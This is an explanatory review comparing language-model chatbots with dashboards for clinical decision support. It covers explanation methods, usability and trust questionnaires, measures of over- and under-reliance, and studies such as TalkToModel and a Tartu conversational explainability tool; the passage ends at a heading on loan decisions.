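# Language-model clinical decision support compared with dashboards: usability, trust and team dynamics

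## Dashboards, chatbots and the measurement of trust

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. The advice has usually come as an alert, a score or a dashboard. A dashboard is a screen of numbers, charts and controls that displays a predictive model's output without any conversation. More recently, developers have added large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so that the clinician can type a question about the prediction and read a reply in prose. The underlying prediction may be the same in both cases.

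With a different interface, clinicians might find the advice easier to access, believe it more readily, act on it more often, or discuss it differently with colleagues. Any of these could happen without the others, so each has to be tested separately.

### One patient, two interfaces

In an invented example, a 64-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after passing black stools, a sign of bleeding in the upper gut. The doctors must decide whether to send her home, keep her for observation or admit her for treatment. A risk model uses the age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, medicines and past diagnoses already in her electronic record. It estimates a single number, the probability that she will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. Her estimate is 26%, and the hospital sends home only patients below 5%.

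The dashboard shows the patient's predicted risk, 26%, as soon as anyone opens her page. Charts below it show how that risk rises or falls with each laboratory value, and sliders let the doctor adjust a value and see how the score changes.

Answering through the language model takes more steps. The doctor types a question, and the software first sorts it by subject. If the doctor asks about the patient's risk, the software fetches the 26% from the risk model and the language model puts it into a sentence. If the doctor asks whether the patient needs an endoscopy (an examination of the gut with a camera) tonight, the software searches a clinical guideline. Its developers have already cut the guideline into sections and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the section whose numbers are closest, and passes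 that text to the language model with the patient's data and the question. The language model then writes the answer. GutGPT, a Yale system, works roughly like this. Chan, You and colleagues (2023) paired it with a dashboard for bleeding patients in *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*.

In this arrangement, a separate risk model calculates the risk and the language model only reports it. This is easy to forget when the number appears in a fluent paragraph about the patient. The extra steps also add sources of error. Even when the risk model is sound, the search can return the wrong section, or the language model can misstate the right one.

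A dashboard shows its output without being asked, whereas a chatbot responds only when somebody types a question, so a doctor who has not thought of a danger will not ask about it. But a dashboard leaves the doctor to work out which panels are relevant to the question, a task that Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, consider far from trivial for people without training in machine learning. Developers can also set up a language model to comment on a record unprompted, so that its output no longer depends on the doctor asking.

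### Explaining the score

A doctor who sees only a prediction of 26% has no reasoning to dispute. Dashboards and chatbots therefore both tend to explain the prediction, often with the same few methods.

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the patient characteristics that produced it. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from a rule in game theory for sharing a payout among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction the model would make on average if it knew nothing about this patient, and gives each characteristic a positive or negative share of the distance from there to the actual prediction. For the invented patient, in percentage points, the sum might run:

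20 (base value) + 9 (low haemoglobin) + 5 (raised urea) + 2 (fast pulse) − 6 (normal blood pressure) − 4 (no liver disease) = 26

The shares must add up to the prediction. The effect of one characteristic can depend on which others are already in the model, so SHAP calculates each share by averaging that characteristic's effect over every order in which the characteristics could be added.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes those values as little as possible. In this case, it might be that her predicted risk would have been 4%, below the hospital's threshold, if her haemoglobin had been 13.1 instead of 10.4 and her urea had been normal. Several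 such explanations can be true, and a doctor may learn more from a handful of them than from only the one with the smallest changes.

What-if analysis reverses this process, so the user picks the change and the model returns the new prediction. The dashboard's sliders work this way. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) built *The What-If Tool*, a general-purpose program for testing models in such hypothetical situations.

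All of these methods describe the model rather than the patient's physiology. Even if the slider shows risk falling as haemoglobin rises, a transfusion may not lower the patient's risk by that amount, because the model has only learned which patients tended to do badly.

The methods also suit different questions. For a study of loan decisions, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, matched each method to a question in ordinary words. A user who asks "Which features mattered most for this prediction?" gets a SHAP explanation, and one who asks "What is the smallest change that would switch it?" gets a counterfactual. In a conversation the user can start from the question, while on a dashboard they have to know which tab holds the answer.

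### Usability and trust, by questionnaire

Usability is how easily and quickly people can learn a system and get what they need from it. Researchers usually measure it with the System Usability Scale (SUS), ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after using a system. The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) gives the first statement as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently." Favourable and unfavourable statements alternate. To calculate the score, researchers subtract 1 from each rating on the odd-numbered statements, subtract each rating on the even-numbered statements from 5, add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. Somebody who gives 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets 3 points on each, for a final score of 75.

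System Usability Scale scores range from 0 to 100, but they are not percentages. A score is meaningful mainly in comparison with the average for other systems, which is about 68 with a standard deviation of 12.5. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, checked that benchmark against 117 published scores for health apps. The average was 76.6 for all the apps and 68.05 without the fitness apps, which made up more than half of the sample. So 68 seems a reasonable benchmark for health software, although the apps were for the general public and a hospital risk tool is rather different.

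The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) is broader. It is a model of why people take up a technology, and its questionnaire measures four beliefs that should predict their intention to use it:

- performance expectancy, the belief that the system will improve one's work;
- effort expectancy, the belief that it is easy to use (despite the name, a high score means little effort);
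- social influence, the sense that colleagues and superiors expect or favour its use;
- facilitating conditions, the belief that the necessary equipment and support are in place.

Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 17 studies of health care workers. Effort expectancy correlated with intention at 0.55 and the other three beliefs at 0.66. Trust, which researchers often add to the original theory, had the strongest correlation, at 0.73. However, these are correlations between questionnaire answers, and few studies have tracked whether clinicians went on to use the tools. A rise in effort expectancy after a session with a chatbot therefore shows that people found it easy to use, but is weak evidence that they will keep using it.

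Trust here means a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers measure with surveys, from reliance, a behaviour they can observe. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the most widely used trust questionnaire. The questionnaire was designed to measure a single factor, but the answers fell into two, trust and distrust. A doctor can presumably have a fair amount of both, which an average of all the items would hide.

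### Reliance, by watching decisions

Reliance is whether a person's decision follows the system's advice. Researchers can measure it by counting how often decisions match the advice. If they also record people's initial judgments, they can count how often people switch to the advice, or calculate the weight of advice. This is how far a person's estimate moved toward the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who first puts a bleeding patient's risk at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 26% and settles on 18% has moved 8 of the 16 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

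Stated trust only partly predicts how far people rely on AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how far they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) surveyed and tested 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found that trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what clinicians do. However, the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

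More reliance is no improvement in itself, since some advice is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and it can fail in two ways, each with its own rate:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given;
- under-reliance rate = correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice given.

The denominators matter. Suppose a department's day doctors and night doctors each receive 100 recommendations to admit a patient or send them home, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong.

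| | Day doctors | Night doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 62 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Under-reliance rate | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 18 ÷ 80 = 22.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 84 | 64 |

The day doctors can to some extent tell good advice from bad, while the night doctors are more likely to follow wrong advice than correct advice and get 20 more patients wrong. A study that reported only agreement would not show this difference, because both groups follow the advice 80% of the time.

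Even a combined score of appropriate reliance can mislead when most of the advice is correct, because anything that makes people agree more often will raise it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They successfully overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall appropriate reliance rose, but there was no sign that participants had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. This result is relevant to language-model decision support because prose explanation is its distinctive feature.

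An over-reliance rate can include errors that doctors made before seeing any advice, as it did in Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists. Each dermatologist judged 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that was deliberately wrong on five images. When the advice was wrong, the final answer was also wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, an over-reliance rate of 56%. In 543 of those 625 cases, the doctor had been wrong before seeing the advice. Doctors who started out right switched to the wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. The more striking failure was that doctors who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time.

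Which figure is right depends on whether an error made by both the person and the AI counts as reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the plain rates and ten used measures limited to cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed. The second approach isolates the influence of the advice much better, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Hospitals rarely ask this of doctors, and it might make people cling to their first answer.

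Raees and Papangelis point to two more gaps that bear on clinical chatbots. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested laypeople or novices, and the measures mostly assume advice that a person can accept or reject as a whole. A chatbot's reply about the bleeding patient might give her risk correctly and recommend a sensible time for the endoscopy, but get a drug dose wrong. A doctor who acts on the risk and the timing but ignores the dose has relied on the reply appropriately, but a researcher can detect this only by scoring each claim separately.

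### What a fair comparison needs

If a trial finds that doctors decide better with a chatbot than with a dashboard, but only the chatbot could quote the treatment guideline, access to the guideline may explain the whole difference. To attribute the improvement to conversation, researchers have to give both interfaces the same information. Barbu and colleagues did this by connecting a chatbot and a dashboard to one heart-disease model with identically configured SHAP, counterfactual and what-if explanations. In a study of loan predictions, He and colleagues likewise gave everyone the same kind of prediction and varied only the interface that explained it.

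Even when a dashboard and a chatbot offer the same information, their users may not see the same parts of it. A dashboard user may glance at every chart, while a chatbot user sees only what their questions bring up. This difference is part of the interface, so a fair trial should keep it and record what each person looked at. A hospital choosing between two finished products may reasonably want to compare them as they are, even if only one includes a guideline, but the result will not show whether the conversational format was what helped.

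The number of participants can also be misleading. Clinicians often work in groups, so some experiments assign whole teams to an interface, as Chan and colleagues did with teams of two to four. Teammates share a screen, hear one another's doubts and usually make a single decision, so their answers are not independent. If one confident registrar dislikes the chatbot, the rest of the team may rate it lower too.

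A standard formula gives the size of the loss. If N people work in teams of m, and teammates' answers have a correlation of r, the trial provides about as much information as N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) people working separately. Sixty clinicians in twenty teams of three therefore provide about as much information as 30 separate clinicians if the correlation is 0.5, and as much as 20 if teammates always agree. If each team makes a decision jointly, there are only 20 decisions to count. An analysis that treats the clinicians as 60 separate people will overstate the certainty of the results. Chance imbalances also matter more, because with ten teams on each side, one unusual team makes up a tenth of its group.

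## How clinicians respond to dashboards without a language model

Clinicians who try a dashboard usually say they like it, so a chatbot that gets high ratings may only be matching dashboards. Far fewer studies have checked whether dashboards change how clinicians treat patients.

### High ratings, little evidence on care

*State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice* (Bucalon, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) reviews 18 dashboards built for doctors. These dashboards display figures on a clinician's or team's past work, such as length of stay or antibiotic prescribing. They do not predict what will happen to a current patient, so the review provides only indirect evidence about decision support.

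Five of the 18 studies used a standard usability questionnaire. Four reported System Usability Scale scores between 73 and 87.5, all above the usual benchmark of 68. In the fifth, participants rated nearly every task easy or very easy. None of the five examined whether care changed once clinicians began using the dashboard.

The ratings did not even reliably indicate whether people could use the dashboards. One dashboard had a median usability score of 73, although its seven testers completed a median of five out of seven tasks. On another, which covered swelling after breast cancer treatment, only one of five participants completed the first task on the page that pooled all the patients, yet the group's median rating for that task was "easy" or better.

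Nine other studies in the review did look at clinical records. Bucalon and colleagues write that seven of these found improvements, but one of their tables lists only two. Seven fits their descriptions of the individual studies better, since at least five of those descriptions include a clear gain.

A dashboard on antibiotic prescribing made no difference in a comparison of practices with and without it. Only 28% of the clinicians opened it in nine months. Those who did prescribed antibiotics at 42% of visits for respiratory infections, against 50% in the comparison group, but clinicians who choose to look at their figures were probably more careful prescribers to begin with.

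Low use also shaped the design of a dashboard that does predict what will happen to individual patients. *Design and Implementation of a Comprehensive AI Dashboard for Real-Time Prediction* (Tsai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan built risk models for eight conditions seen in its emergency departments, including pneumonia, chest pain and brain trauma. At first staff had to request each prediction, and they seldom did. The hospital then built a dashboard that finds every patient with one of the eight conditions, updates the risks every ten minutes and turns a patient's bed number red when any predicted risk reaches 50%.

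After a month's pilot, seven physicians and three nurses gave the dashboard average ratings above 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, usefulness and acceptance. Patients whose physicians consulted the predictions also seemed to do better than the rest, but physicians chose when to consult them, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The tool's history is more useful than either result, because emergency staff who had no time to request a prediction may not have time to question a chatbot either.

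### Trust changed but agreement did not

Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, measured both what doctors said about a system and what they decided. They recruited 47 critical-care physicians from five Israeli hospitals and gave them a simulated system that predicted bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. Each physician worked through three written cases on one of three interfaces. All the interfaces had the same charts, which tracked ten measurements over time, and differed only in the panel beside them:

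- one listed the ten variables that mattered most to the algorithm, which doctors do not usually use to assess a patient;
- another listed the current values that doctors normally check, with the normal range for each;
- the last had those same familiar values, but the physician had to type them in from the written case before seeing anything else.

The first two interfaces tested information relevancy, meaning how far the content met the user's needs. The last two tested interactivity. After exploring the screen, the physician pressed a button to get the prediction and then recorded whether they agreed with it. The number of agreements, from zero to three, was the behavioural measure of trust. At the end, physicians completed a 14-item questionnaire on how understandable, competent and reliable the system seemed.

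Agreement did not differ between the interfaces, but with 15 or 16 physicians on each and only four possible scores, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. On the questionnaire, physicians who saw the algorithm's own variables reported less trust than those who saw the familiar ones. The overall difference was borderline (p = 0.05), but the difference for technical competence was much clearer (p < 0.001). This is a problem for explainable AI because the panel that revealed most about the model lowered trust. Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar variables confused the physicians and strengthened their sense of dealing with a black box.

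Having to type in the values did not change trust. Physicians who rated their interface as more interactive reported more trust, but they gave both ratings in the same sitting, and people who like a system tend to rate it higher on everything. The same problem affects the link between trust and the perceived relevance of the information. The evidence for relevance is slightly better, because physicians who agreed with all three predictions rated the information as more relevant than those who agreed with none. No other comparison between agreement groups was significant.

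In this experiment, "interactive" meant copying numbers from one place to another, which Katzburg and colleagues suspect the physicians found dull or redundant. Typing a question and getting an answer is a very different activity, so the experiment is a poor guide to how doctors would respond to conversation.

A larger gap is that every prediction in the experiment was accurate. The only mistake doctors could make with the advice was to reject it, so an interface that made them accept advice less critically would have looked like a success.

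*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations in which some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. Physicians looked at unsafe recommendations significantly more than at safe ones, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when a recommendation was unsafe, even though an explanation might have exposed the error. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much they had looked at them.

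Explanations do not always improve clinicians' attitudes. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a recommendation did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most had responded favourably to the recommendation alone, and those with less expertise found it more helpful.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

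Agreement is harder to count when the advice has several parts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used AI advice on cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The clinicians used anonymised records of past patients to decide whether to change each patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

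The advice came from a real model, trained on the records of 18,143 patients. The model assigns each patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements, then recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses has the best estimated survival for that group. Nobody knows whether its recommendations are right, and experts often disagree about sepsis treatment. The researchers deliberately chose four cases in which the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

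Each clinician chose a treatment for all four patients while thinking aloud. They had no AI advice for the first, a one-line written recommendation for the second, and the same kind of recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, a bar chart compared five possible treatments. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the SHAP chart than when it was only the written line. Since everyone saw the displays in the same order, familiarity with the system may explain some of that difference.

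The displays made little difference to decisions. Clinicians chose the treatment the model recommended in 10 of 24 decisions (about 42%) with each version of the display, compared with 8 of 24 (33%) when they saw no advice.

It would be easy to conclude that the clinicians ignored the advice, but their other choices suggest otherwise. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched the usual choice of the senior physicians in the study. With AI, only 50% did. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the usual choice, just six matched the model's recommendation in full. These differences were not statistically significant, but they fit with what the clinicians said aloud. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

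| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan in every case |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and changed, rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Took each recommendation whole or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

One negotiator had no real objection to a small vasopressor dose but preferred to give fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. Another already agreed with the general plan and was glad to leave the exact amount of fluid to the AI. One clinician was put off by the recommended dose, comparing 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The negotiators rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 among everyone else, although even they made half of their decisions without any influence from it.

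A simple tally of agreement would count the doctor who postponed the vasopressor as rejecting the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians weighed several options and overrode the model when they had a specific reason. That seems a fair description of good judgment, but it does not make the resulting treatment safe. The model estimates the value of a combination of doses given over four hours, so the estimate does not apply when a doctor gives only half of the combination or gives it in a different order.

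Clinicians in this study questioned and adapted the AI's advice when the interface showed only a line of text and some charts. If clinicians also do this with a chatbot, the chatbot has not necessarily made them more critical.

The SHAP chart explained why the model had put a patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get fluids instead of vasopressors. One clinician could not see how a low urea level led to that recommendation and rejected it. A chatbot might remove this obstacle by letting clinicians ask, but its answer would be of little use unless the software could retrieve the model's actual basis for the choice. Other objections had nothing to do with the interface. Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of the patient's response to having their legs raised, and the model had no access to either.

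### Plain wording on a dashboard

Reading a SHAP chart requires some knowledge of how such charts work. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of predictions that came with explanations. Four studies reported that staff had trouble with SHAP plots or values. One participant objected, "I am not a mathematician." Staff generally wanted simple terms, clear labels and a short summary, with more detail on request. Many also wanted to know what to do next, which a list of contributing factors does not show.

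Not all clinicians have this difficulty. Most of those interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study in cardiovascular care, thought SHAP excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient, and would keep counterfactual explanations for doubtful cases. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, about a tool for people with the nerve disease ALS, says that clinicians may understand SHAP values but need an additional explanation in words to understand them well enough.

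Adding text to charts seems to help, at least in people's own judgement. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts compared several ways of explaining a system that analyses clinical text. They found the standard SHAP displays, which scored individual words, harder to interpret than all the new formats. They gave their highest ratings to charts organised by symptom with a written summary. This format both grouped words by symptom and added a summary, and the grouping would probably help on its own. Still, six of the experts' 20 comments specifically favoured combining graphs with text.

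*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effect of how an explanation is presented from that of the method used to produce it, in experiments with medical students and the general public. It compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method that removes one characteristic at a time and records how the prediction changes. Participants said they understood occlusion better and trusted it more. Once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between occlusion explained in text and SHAP shown as a chart. They concluded that a preference for text explained the result. This is plausible, and their other findings also pointed to format, but those two explanations differ in method as well.

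Van Dort and colleagues advise designers not to put critical data in narrative text, and one clinician in their review preferred tables, grids or graphs to paragraphs. A short sentence beside a chart may therefore suit clinicians better than the long written answers that chatbots tend to produce.

A dashboard can explain a risk score in a sentence without a language model. For an invented patient with a bleeding gut, it could print: "Risk 26%, above the 5% limit for discharge. Main reasons: low haemoglobin and raised urea." Software can fill in a fixed template from the risk score and the SHAP values, without adding invented facts. If a chatbot does better in a trial than a dashboard of unlabelled SHAP bars, the doctors may just have preferred to read the reasons in ordinary words. Testing the value of conversation itself requires a dashboard that also gives the reasons in words. The test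 must also include some wrong predictions, because a clearer sentence can make a wrong score more convincing too.

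## The same model explained by dashboard and by conversation

Three experiments come close to isolating the effect of conversation, because each explained a single predictive model through both a dashboard and a chatbot. Two recruited people with healthcare backgrounds and asked them to find things out about the model. The third recruited members of the public and used loan applications, but it is the only one that gave participants wrong predictions to accept or reject.

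### TalkToModel

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) used a language model only to translate the user's question into a short command, in a small language that the developers designed for questions about predictive models. Unlike the language models in today's chatbots, it never writes a reply.

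For example, the language model turns "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" into the command *filter age greater than 35 and topk 3*. Ordinary software then selects the patients over 35, ranks the characteristics by their importance to the predictions for that group, and puts the top three into a ready-made sentence. The numbers in the reply come straight from the calculation, so the language model can't invent them.

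The translator was T5, a small language model that needed training for each new dataset. The developers wrote 687 question templates with matching commands and filled the blanks with names and values from the data, which typically produced 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. As T5 wrote a command, the software blocked any word that would break the rules of the command language, so the command would always run.

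The command may still be the wrong one. To test this, the developers wrote 50 questions about diabetes data, had online workers rephrase them and kept 190 of the new versions. T5 produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of these. Accuracy was 84.4% when the training examples included a command with the same structure and 51.2% when they did not. A wrong command can produce a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user asked. The reply restates the group it covers, such as patients over 30, so an attentive reader might notice the error.

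For the comparison with a dashboard, Slack and colleagues recruited 45 health care workers through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They included doctors, pharmacists and dentists, as well as project managers and medical scribes. Forty-three of the 45 knew nothing about machine learning or had only read articles about it. Another 13 participants had graduate-level training in the subject.

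The dashboard was explainerdashboard, a popular open-source program with separate tabs for feature importance, individual predictions and what-if analysis. Both tools explained the same model, which predicted diabetes from eight characteristics such as glucose, age and body mass index. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with one tool and five similar questions with the other. The order of the tools and the set of questions used with each were random. Participants who could not find an answer could choose "could not determine".

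The health care workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard. Of those answers, 91.8% were right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard, so they got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question, which seems to cover both groups of participants, was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

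Most of the health care workers also preferred the chatbot. In the final questionnaire, 82.2% agreed that it was easier to use and 73.3% that they would be more likely to use it in future. The machine-learning specialists were less keen, with only seven of the 13 saying they would be more likely to use it. Yet every answer they gave with TalkToModel was right, compared with 62.5% of their answers with the dashboard. One said they would almost always rather look at the data and reach their own conclusion.

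Much of the chatbot's advantage came from needing less navigation. Two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction accounted for 47.4% of the health care workers' mistakes on the dashboard. To answer them, people had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of a single prediction, select the correct patient and rank the features. With the chatbot, they only had to type the question. This helps busy clinicians, who may give up on a tool before they reach the right screen.

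The test probably favored the chatbot somewhat, because its questions required operations built into TalkToModel's language, such as ranking within a subgroup or recalculating a probability after a fall in body mass index. Clinicians with vaguer questions might do less well. The explanations also differed slightly, since TalkToModel compares several feature-attribution methods and picks the one most faithful to the model, while the dashboard uses SHAP. That difference alone seems unlikely to have halved the time.

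A more serious limit is that every question was about the model's output. Even the question about how many people the model had wrongly predicted to have diabetes only required a count. Participants never had to decide whether a particular patient had diabetes or whether to believe a prediction.

Even so, the health care workers' trust in TalkToModel rose as they used it. At first they "somewhat agreed" that they trusted it for understanding machine-learning models, and by the last question they "agreed". They had learned that TalkToModel was easy to use, but they had not tested whether the diabetes model was any good. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to understand could create "a false sense of trust" among people without technical expertise.

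### Function calling and the Explainability Assistant

Newer language models can translate questions into commands without special training for each dataset. The technique is called function calling, and OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, sets out five steps. For the invented patient with a bleeding gut, they would go like this:

1. The hospital's software sends the language model the doctor's question and a list of functions. Each function has a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One might be called *get_risk* and need a patient number.
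2. The language model replies with a function call, such as *get_risk(patient 17)*.
3. The hospital's software runs the function, which returns 26%.
4. The software sends that result back to the language model.
5. The language model writes the answer: "Her predicted risk is 26%."

The language model writes the final sentence, so it could still misstate the number. Step 4 also sends information about the patient to whichever company runs the language model.

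The Explainability Assistant, which Barbu and colleagues built at the University of Tartu in Estonia, leaves out the last two steps. Its language model receives the question, part of the earlier conversation and descriptions of 20 functions. If a user asks for patient 42's prediction and the features that contributed most to it, the language model returns two function calls and a sentence about what it will retrieve. The Assistant's software then runs both functions and displays the results in fixed templates, without passing them to the language model.

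Barbu and colleagues call this arrangement "Zero-Leakage" and give three reasons for it. Patient records and explanations stay on the institution's own system. The language model cannot misquote a result it has not received. Users can see the function calls, so they can spot a misunderstanding and rephrase the question.

The name is slightly overstated, because the language-model provider still receives whatever the user types. A doctor who includes a patient's name or a blood result in a question sends that information outside the hospital.

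The design also does not prevent the system from returning a correct result for the wrong patient. The Tartu team tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. When a request did not specify a patient, two of them, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 without notifying the user. The team used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in its user study, mainly because it was stable and easy to connect. Gemini handled 86.9% of the turns correctly, but only two of the 15 in which the request conflicted with the earlier conversation. The best model in the test, a version of Gemma 4, got 13 of those 15 right.

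Keeping results from the language model also prevents it from drawing a conclusion from them. One participant found that the Assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor. In this respect, the Assistant and TalkToModel are both closer to a dashboard with a typed search box than to a chatbot that can discuss a patient. Both studies therefore compare typing a question with looking for the right tab, and provide little evidence about the fluent prose that most people associate with language models.

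### What five participants did with it

Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and excluded five, whose questionnaires showed signs of improper AI help or other dishonest participation to get the 25-euro gift card. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student, and students of physiotherapy and public health. They worked online without supervision.

The model they examined was a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. It predicted heart disease and was right for 80% of the patients in a test set. The dashboard was explainerdashboard again. On each interface, participants answered six questions, one of which asked for their opinion of a feature and had no correct answer. The other five went as follows:

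| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a patient's prediction | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Find the effect of changing one feature | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Name the feature that contributed most to a patient's prediction | 4 of 5 correct | 0 of 5 correct |
| Describe the model (chatbot) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 correct | 2 of 5 gave a real description |
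| Find a change that alters the prediction | 5 of 5 gave a real answer | 4 of 5 gave a real answer |

The widest gap was in naming the top feature. With the chatbot, four participants correctly named resting blood pressure for patient 39. With the dashboard, all five wrongly answered "thal" (thalassaemia status) for patient 55. Thal was the most important feature across all patients, and Barbu and colleagues conclude that the dashboard confused people by showing the overall ranking next to the explanation for one patient.

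The participants' comments suggest that something else may have confused them. One wrote, "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me." Another answered "thal = 3.0" and remarked that the population average was only the starting point. A value of 3.0 belongs to an individual patient, and the population average sounds like the base value from which a SHAP explanation starts. These two may have found the right chart but wondered whether its first bar counted as a feature. It is hard to tell, because the paper does not state which feature contributed most for patient 55. A clearer label might have fixed this problem without any conversation.

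The comparison has a flaw that the TalkToModel study avoided. Although the explanations matched, every participant answered the same set of questions with the chatbot and a different set with the dashboard, and only the order varied. Patient 55 may have been a harder case than patient 39, and describing a dataset is a different task from describing a model.

When asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, a participant named "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that was translating the questions. This mistake could only have happened with the chatbot. Someone who makes it may trust a prediction because they have found Gemini helpful with other things, although Gemini played no part in the prediction.

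Participants rated the chatbot higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, each by a median of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was zero for trust and for likelihood of future use. The participant with the most clinical experience gave the two interfaces identical ratings throughout.

Three of the five gave interviews, and all three wanted a tool that combined the interfaces. One would put the chatbot in a panel on the dashboard, while another would put charts in the chat. Two missed features they knew from ChatGPT and Claude, such as a visible history of their questions. The third thought a dashboard suited a clinic better because it showed the user's expertise. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that some professionals may dislike a chatbot for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

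Some complaints applied to both interfaces. A participant who worked in Estonian primary care pointed out that family doctors there do not have one of the model's inputs, the number of major vessels seen on an X-ray examination, and measure cholesterol in different units.

A study of five people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of five will run into it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it affects 10%, the chance is 41%. The mix-up over Gemini shows that users can confuse the two models, so designers should label them clearly. But one of five participants making this mistake is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

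The sample is also too small to establish which interface is more accurate. Four participants named the top feature correctly with the chatbot but not with the dashboard, and none did the reverse. If the interfaces were equal, a split that lopsided among four people would still occur one time in eight. Even if all five had done better with the chatbot, the chance would have been one in 16, which is above the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. Barbu and colleagues therefore do no significance tests and treat the study as a guide to designing their next prototype.

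### Loan decisions with some wrong advice

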